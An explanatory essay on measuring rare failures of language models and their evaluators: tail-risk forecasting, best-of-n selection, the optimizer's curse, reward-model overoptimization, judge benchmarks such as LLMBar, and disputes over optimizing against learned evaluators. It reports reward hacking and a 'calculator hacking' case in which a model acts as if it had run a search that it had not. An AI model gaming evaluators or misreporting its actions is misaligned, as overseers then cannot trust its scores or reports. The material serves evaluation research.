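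Active testing did badly when the larger Llama 2 served as its own surrogate on SST-2, a set of sentences from movie reviews. Berrada and colleagues traced the problem to wrong labels. The model gave 45 of the recorded labels a probability below 0.7%, and 75% of those were wrong. Of the 136 labels below 5%, 67% were wrong. The method worked again after the researchers removed those 136 sentences.

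The surrogate probably caused the trouble by classifying mislabeled sentences correctly. It would have predicted almost no loss on a mislabeled sentence that both copies of the model got right, so the program would seldom have picked one. When the program did pick one, a large weight would have multiplied the sentence's enormous loss and thrown off the whole estimate. The smaller surrogate had no such problem on the same data, perhaps because its predictions were less confident. The repair also has a drawback, because about a third of the 136 sentences had correct labels. Those were real, confident mistakes, and a test without them makes the model look better than it is.

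### Failures too rare to sample

Weighted sampling still needs some failures in the sample. A test of a language model might use a thousand questions, while people send popular models billions a day. A harmful response that occurs once in a million answers would probably not appear in the test, but it would occur about a thousand times in every billion answers.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each question by using the partial randomness of a language model's answers. A question that has produced only good answers still has some probability of producing a bad one, which they call its elicitation probability. For one exact bad answer, researchers can calculate this probability from those the model gives to each successive word, without waiting for the model to write the answer.

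Small probabilities add up. If n questions have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). With 100,000 questions at 1 in 100,000 each, that is 63%. Often, though, a few questions carry most of the risk, so Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst question will be:

1. Draw a test sample of questions from the same source as the questions expected in use, and measure each one's elicitation probability p.
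2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. In a sample of 1,000 questions, these run from about the top 1% to the top 0.1%.
4. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of questions expected in use, and convert the score there back to a probability.

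The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in big samples behave. For many distributions, it implies that −log p for the worst question shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 questions has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 and 10⁻¹, or 10%, for the worst of 100,000. A test of 1,000 questions would almost certainly have found no bad answers, but the elicitation probabilities would still have indicated the risk at larger scale.

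Like a filter, this method selects only the most extreme cases, but it also uses their ranks in a sample of known size, so it can provide some information about frequency.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a model to write 100,000 requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes and models, predictions were that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the top ten. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they make a model look safer than it is.

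Most of these tests used the probability of one exact wording, although a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers generated at least 100 answers per request and counted those that contained a key word. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

The forecasts extend to at most about a thousand times the size of the test sample, far short of going from a thousand questions to billions. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so an unusual sample can also tilt it. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when people's questions differ from those in the sample, as they would if attackers learned from failed attempts. A developer who relies on these forecasts is assuming that future questions will resemble past ones.

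Other methods use importance sampling, which makes failures more common in the sample and then corrects for this with weights. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applied it to the answers a model gives to harmful requests. For most requests, 1,000 weighted samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. But importance sampling over inputs often finds nothing that triggers the rarest failures, and the estimate then falls to zero, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model but regularly shifts effort toward unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure.

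### OpenAI's hard tests and ordinary traffic

In October 2025, OpenAI published results from hard tests alongside figures from ordinary use. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that after an update to the default model, GPT-5, the share of responses that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27% to 92% on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI built such tests around cases its existing models weren't handling well, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

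The post also estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures measure how common such conversations are, not how often ChatGPT responds badly to them. OpenAI gave only relative changes in the rate of bad responses in ordinary traffic, so readers couldn't work out the rate itself. The table shows those changes beside the ones implied by the test scores.

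| Subject | Fall in bad responses on the hard test | Estimated fall in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 89% (from 73% to 8%) | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | about 80% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 65% |

For mental health and emotional reliance, the hard tests showed the larger improvement. Those two tests were new, and the older version of GPT-5 may have been among the models whose poor responses OpenAI used to build them. If so, it scored low partly because OpenAI chose examples it had handled badly, and any different model would have shown some of the improvement.

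The traffic figures can also be wrong, because the system that finds these conversations makes mistakes. Real cases are so rare that even an accurate detector can flag more false cases than real ones, as with hate speech on random web pages. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease.

A later study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports actual failure rates for OpenAI's models on a set called Challenging Prompts and in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. The set consists of real users' prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, so they are natural adversarial examples for those models. Some of the results for GPT-5.4 are below.

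| Type of disallowed content | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 responses in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

The ratio between the two columns varies by category. The failure rate on hard prompts is about 60 times the rate in traffic for sexual content and about 1,200 times for violence. For non-violent wrongdoing, the hard prompts produced no failures, but about 11 in every 100,000 responses to ordinary users were failures.

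Changes in the failure rate on the hard prompts weren't a reliable guide to changes in traffic either. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, failures involving sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the hard prompts but rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 in traffic. Across several releases, Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which the traffic rate for some category changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The hard-prompt rate moved in the same direction in seven of them. Three of the other six cases concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any hard prompt, so the hard-prompt rate stayed at zero.

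Williams and colleagues instead take a random sample of recent conversations, remove the old model's last response, and have the new model write another. This method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 for the predicted rates. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues blame most of the large errors on differences between the simulation and the real product. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall, because many rates had barely changed.

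Even the traffic figures give failure rates only for a particular source of conversations. They exclude business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A language model did the grading, so its mistakes affect every rate.

The sample for GPT-5.4 had about 700,000 conversations. If a failure that the grader could recognize never appeared in a sample that size, the 3/n bound would put its rate below about 1 in 230,000. Williams and colleagues set a more cautious limit of about 1 in 35,000 for new kinds of misbehavior, because they assumed that their audit would reliably notice one only if it occurred at least ten times. The simulation would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations, and for failures that rare they still recommend tests that deliberately look for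 them.

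## What happens when an evaluator's own scores do the selecting

Developers can search for an evaluator's rare failures deliberately, but a program that picks answers by the evaluator's scores may also select them by accident. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 answers to a question, 600 good and 400 bad, and an evaluator approves 580 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones. A researcher who knows which answers are good can filter this pool and keep the 50 that the evaluator misjudged. An optimizer, meaning any procedure that searches for high scores, uses only the scores and keeps the highest-scoring answer. If that answer is one of the 30 bad ones the evaluator approved, the optimizer has selected a mistake that the researcher's filter would also have kept.

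The 20 good answers that the evaluator rejected also go into the researcher's set. They hardly affect the optimizer, because it has 580 other good answers to choose from. The main risk to an optimizer is overratings, where the evaluator scores a bad input too high.

### Best-of-n selection

The simplest optimizer is best-of-n selection, which draws n candidates and takes the one an evaluator scores highest. Developers use it to get better answers from a language model without retraining the model. Suppose that a share p of the candidates are bad answers that the evaluator scores above every good one. As with failures in a random sample, n independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If at least one turns up, a bad answer wins. Best-of-n therefore picks a bad answer of this kind with probability

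1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.1%, this is 1% at n = 10, 10% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 1,000. Only one random answer in a thousand would be one of these failures, but someone who always received the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers would get one most of the time.

The calculation assumes that the overrated answers beat every good one, that the draws are independent, and that p is the same for every question. If some good answers score just as high, the overrated ones will win less often. The average p is also not enough to predict how often best-of-n will fail, because p can vary across questions. Suppose 99% of questions have no overrated answers and the other 1% have p = 10%. The average is still 0.1%, but best-of-1,000 now fails on only about 1% of questions, because it almost always fails on those questions and never on the rest.

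Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that a similar expression limits the effect of a defect in less extreme cases. If the defect affects only the top-scoring share δ of answers, it can change the average quality of best-of-n by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the gap between the best and worst possible answers. A defect in the top 0.1% therefore barely affects a test with n = 10. With n = 64, about half the winners come from the top 1% of answers, so an evaluator's accuracy over all answers may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the ones it selects.

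### The optimizer's curse

Selection can mislead even when the evaluator makes no large mistakes. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error. The answer with the highest score probably has both high quality and an error in its favor, so its score overstates its quality. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It is a case of regression to the mean, which also made ImageNetV2 harder than its builders intended.

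Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the size of the effect. If the quality X and the error Z are independent and normally distributed, and the errors average zero, an answer with score s has an expected quality of

E[X] + (s − E[X]) × Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When the two variances are equal, half of an answer's apparent advantage is real. For example, if both variances are 1, the best-scoring of 100 answers will score about 3.5 points above average but be only about 1.8 points better than average. A perfect evaluator would have found one 2.5 points better than average. Errors of this kind reduce the benefit of optimization but never reverse it, so selection still helps, and a larger n would help more.

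*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect when language models rewrote their own instructions and kept each rewrite that scored better. The evaluator was a set of test questions, and the error came from its small size. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on questions not used for selection. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. Scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported improvement, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

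In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities using a model's predictions of who will find work where. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one, but the standard evaluation method produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. They also prove that false gains can arise even if the model is accurate on past data and a different model, trained on separate data, evaluates the result. Both models can err in the same direction on the unusual choices that the optimizer tends to select.

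### When more samples make the result worse

Gao and colleagues also found that increasing n can make the selected answers worse. They trained reward models of various sizes to imitate a fixed one and treated that one's scores as the true quality, which saved them from paying people to grade answers. They then used the imitators to choose the best of n answers. The imitators' scores kept rising with n, but the true score rose and then fell, following the formula

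R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

The quantity under the root is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with an experiment up to n = 60,000. Between those two values of n, d grows only from 2.4 to 3.2, so best-of-n can need many more samples to lower the true score much further.

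Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, since they only slow the improvement. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that errors independent of quality can also wipe out the benefit if their distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. For a score to be extremely high, either the quality or the error must be extreme. If the errors have a much heavier tail than the quality, the error is almost always the extreme one, and the expected quality of the highest-scoring answers falls back to the average. If the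 errors have a light enough tail, the expected quality keeps improving.

Reward models' errors may not be independent of quality, however. Gui and colleagues prove that if the errors vary most among the worst answers, even normally distributed errors will eventually make best-of-n worse than picking at random. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, looked for this pattern in reward models' scores for 10,000 answers to each of a large number of math and programming problems. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. If both kinds of score are normally distributed, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

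n* = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)),

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for right answers, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those for wrong answers. Suppose the standard deviations are 1 and 1.4. If right answers score one point higher on average, n* is about 23. If they score two points higher, it is about 270,000. A modest difference between evaluators can therefore decide whether a given n is harmless or well past the turning point.

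At small n, such failures seem to be uncommon. Gui and colleagues examined 65 pairings of a reward model with a task, using 32 answers per question. In six pairings, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than answers overall. Among these six, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a random one when Starling-7B was the reward model, and 7.6 points less often with Nemotron-340B, a far larger model. Choosing a limit on n using half of the questions raised accuracy on the other half by about nine points for these six pairings. These results don't cover more than 32 samples per question.

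### LLMBar

Other researchers have tested evaluators on sets filtered by an evaluator's mistakes. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers. In each pair, only one answer follows the instruction, and the evaluator has to pick it.

They designed 319 of the pairs to mislead. For the largest group, they took an instruction, found a similar but distinct one in the same dataset, and paired a weak model's answer to the first with a better writer's answer to the second. The second answer is often more polished but responds to the wrong request. Four evaluators based on ChatGPT judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped a pair if most of the eight judgments were right. They then checked the remaining pairs by hand and edited some of them.

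LLMBar calls its other 100 pairs "natural" because they come from existing comparisons of answers. They aren't natural adversarial examples, since nobody selected them for an evaluator's mistakes. The adversarial pairs qualify only in the looser sense. The group that uses answers to similar instructions comes closest, because those polished answers already existed and suited the requests they were written for.

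| Evaluator | Natural pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 96.0% | 82.8% |
| Reward model trained on people's judgments | 70.0% | 38.0% |
| Reward model trained on language models' judgments | 68.0% | 31.1% |

Experts agreed on 57 of 60 adversarial pairs, or 95%, so most of the pairs have a clear answer. Both reward models scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, although neither had done the filtering. Weak evaluators making random errors would have scored about 50%, so these models must have systematically rated the polished answers higher.

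Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, found the same preference in four open models trained specifically as judges. On the pairs with answers to similar instructions, the four judges scored between 16.5% and 23.1%. One of them, JudgeLM, had scored 82.4% on its own developers' test, nearly as high as GPT-4's 84.2%. A judge can evidently do well on a familiar kind of test and still strongly prefer one kind of bad answer. These judges are now old and small, so their scores are evidence of how evaluators can fail, but not of how often current ones do.

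### Wrong labels in tests of evaluators

Newer tests of judges and reward models have many doubtful labels. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) ran 114 models on seven sets of questions. Four of the sets (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench) test whether a model can pick the better answer. For each question, they fitted one curve on which the chance of matching the recorded answer approaches 100% as models get stronger, and another on which it approaches zero. They flagged the 874 questions, out of about 19,000, that the second curve fitted better. GPT-5.4, which reviewed other strong models' opinions of the labels, judged 81% of the flagged questions to be mislabeled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the rest.

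| Questions | How the builders set the right answer | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard chat | A model added errors to a good answer, and people checked the result | 32% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | A program checked one requirement | 21% |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | Copied from an earlier test | 14% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | People checked the pairs, including some like LLMBar's | 10% |
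| GSM8K, school math | Taken from the original math problems | under 1% |

Some labels are plainly wrong. In one pair about business etiquette in Japan, the answer labeled better says women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Others are debatable, such as those for the hard chat questions in RM-Bench, which pair a short correct answer with a detailed one that contains an error. A reader might reasonably prefer the detailed answer if the error is minor.

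As with the medical questions that twelve models all got wrong, a flag can also indicate a shared weakness, such as a preference for detailed answers even when they contain errors. So Land and Bikel treat a flag as a reason to review a question, not as a new label.

In the audit, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on tests that ask for the better answer, compared with 38% for other reward models. It may have been trained on some of the test questions, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to tests of this kind. Either would raise its score without making it a better judge of new answers.

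Labels are a bigger problem for judge models than for image classifiers because the right answer is often an opinion. Zeng and colleagues noted that people agreed with one another only 66% and 63% of the time in two earlier tests of judges, where chance was 50%. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, add that researchers usually validate judge models against human ratings that may themselves be unreliable. They looked at three papers that checked judge models against the same rated summaries, and only one gave the judge the definition of fluency that the human raters had used.

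### From natural failures to the risk of optimization

To conclude from natural failures that optimizing against an evaluator will produce bad results, one needs four premises:

1. The evaluator misjudges some ordinary inputs.
2. Some of those errors are overratings large enough to beat the good candidates.
3. The optimizer tries enough candidates to reach them.
4. No other check removes the overrated candidates.

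Filtered datasets are good evidence that evaluators misjudge ordinary inputs. Classifiers that weren't used to filter ImageNet-A also fail on its images, which shows that such errors are often shared.

The evidence for overrating is more mixed. An optimizer searching for good pictures of dragonflies would pass over the dragonflies in ImageNet-A, because the classifier failed to recognize them. ImageNet-O is more relevant, because the same optimizer might choose an unknown object that the classifier had confidently labeled "dragonfly". In LLMBar's adversarial pairs, a judge model similarly scores an answer to the wrong request above a correct one.

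Each LLMBar pair, however, contains only one good answer, which for the largest group came from a weak model. In best-of-1,000, an overrated answer may have to outscore hundreds of good ones, some of which the evaluator will also score very highly. Testing whether a bad answer would be selected would require comparing the highest-scoring bad answers with the highest-scoring good ones, as Gui and colleagues did with their pools of 32.

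Filtered datasets can't show whether an optimizer will try enough candidates. That depends on p for the optimizer's source, and estimating p requires a random sample from that source. The dataset may also come from a quite different source. For example, LLMBar includes answers to the wrong request by design, and a language model might rarely write such answers when given the right one.

Whether another check would remove the bad candidates depends on the whole system. A developer can run a program's tests before accepting it, have people read the winning answers, or stop sampling before the scores become unreliable. Yano and colleagues propose deciding when to stop by estimating n* from the scores alone. When more samples reduced accuracy, their method gave better results than ordinary best-of-n with fewer samples.

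### The dispute over learned evaluators

Some researchers expect strong optimizers to find an evaluator's errors. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) argue that when a learned model stands in for a human goal, an optimizer may exploit the model's flaws much as an attacker would, so the model needs to withstand adversarial inputs. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the true score fell even though nothing was trying to deceive the reward models, which supports this argument. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) cite a theoretical model by Marklund and colleagues in which an agent that optimizes over a large range of outcomes causes a catastrophe with high probability.

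Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case*, doubts that small differences between a learned goal and the intended one must be disastrous. Grace points to image generators, which learned from photographs to produce convincing faces, although nobody could have written down exactly what makes a face look right. If models can learn values as well as they have learned faces, the remaining errors may not matter much.

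The comparison is weaker for strong optimization than for ordinary use. A face generator produces typical faces, but an optimizer would look for the picture that a face evaluator scores highest, which may not be typical. Grace's argument is stronger if the optimizer only chooses among realistic candidates, as best-of-n does, since the original model could have written every answer it selects from. In 59 of Gui and colleagues' 65 pairings, the top-scoring answers were no less accurate than the rest.

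Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of the heavy tails that would make the highest scores worthless. Starling-7B's scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. A direct search for text with extreme scores found only modestly higher ones, on text the chat model would almost never have written. These results are reassuring about two small reward models from 2024 or earlier, but 16,000 answers are too few to reveal an overrating that occurs once in a million.

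More training data would make an evaluator safer to optimize against, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad and colleagues found that the best achievable improvement in true quality is roughly proportional to √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence from the original model's answers. For best-of-n, K is the quantity under the root in Gao and colleagues' formula. Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimization adds nothing and may do harm. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%.

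Reinforcement learning can go further than best-of-n, because it repeatedly adjusts the model toward answers that score highly. If some overrated answers turn up early in training, the model will learn to write more of them. p will then rise as training continues, and an estimate based on the original model's answers will be too low. Gao and colleagues found that the true score eventually fell under reinforcement learning too. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves may no longer hold once models can.
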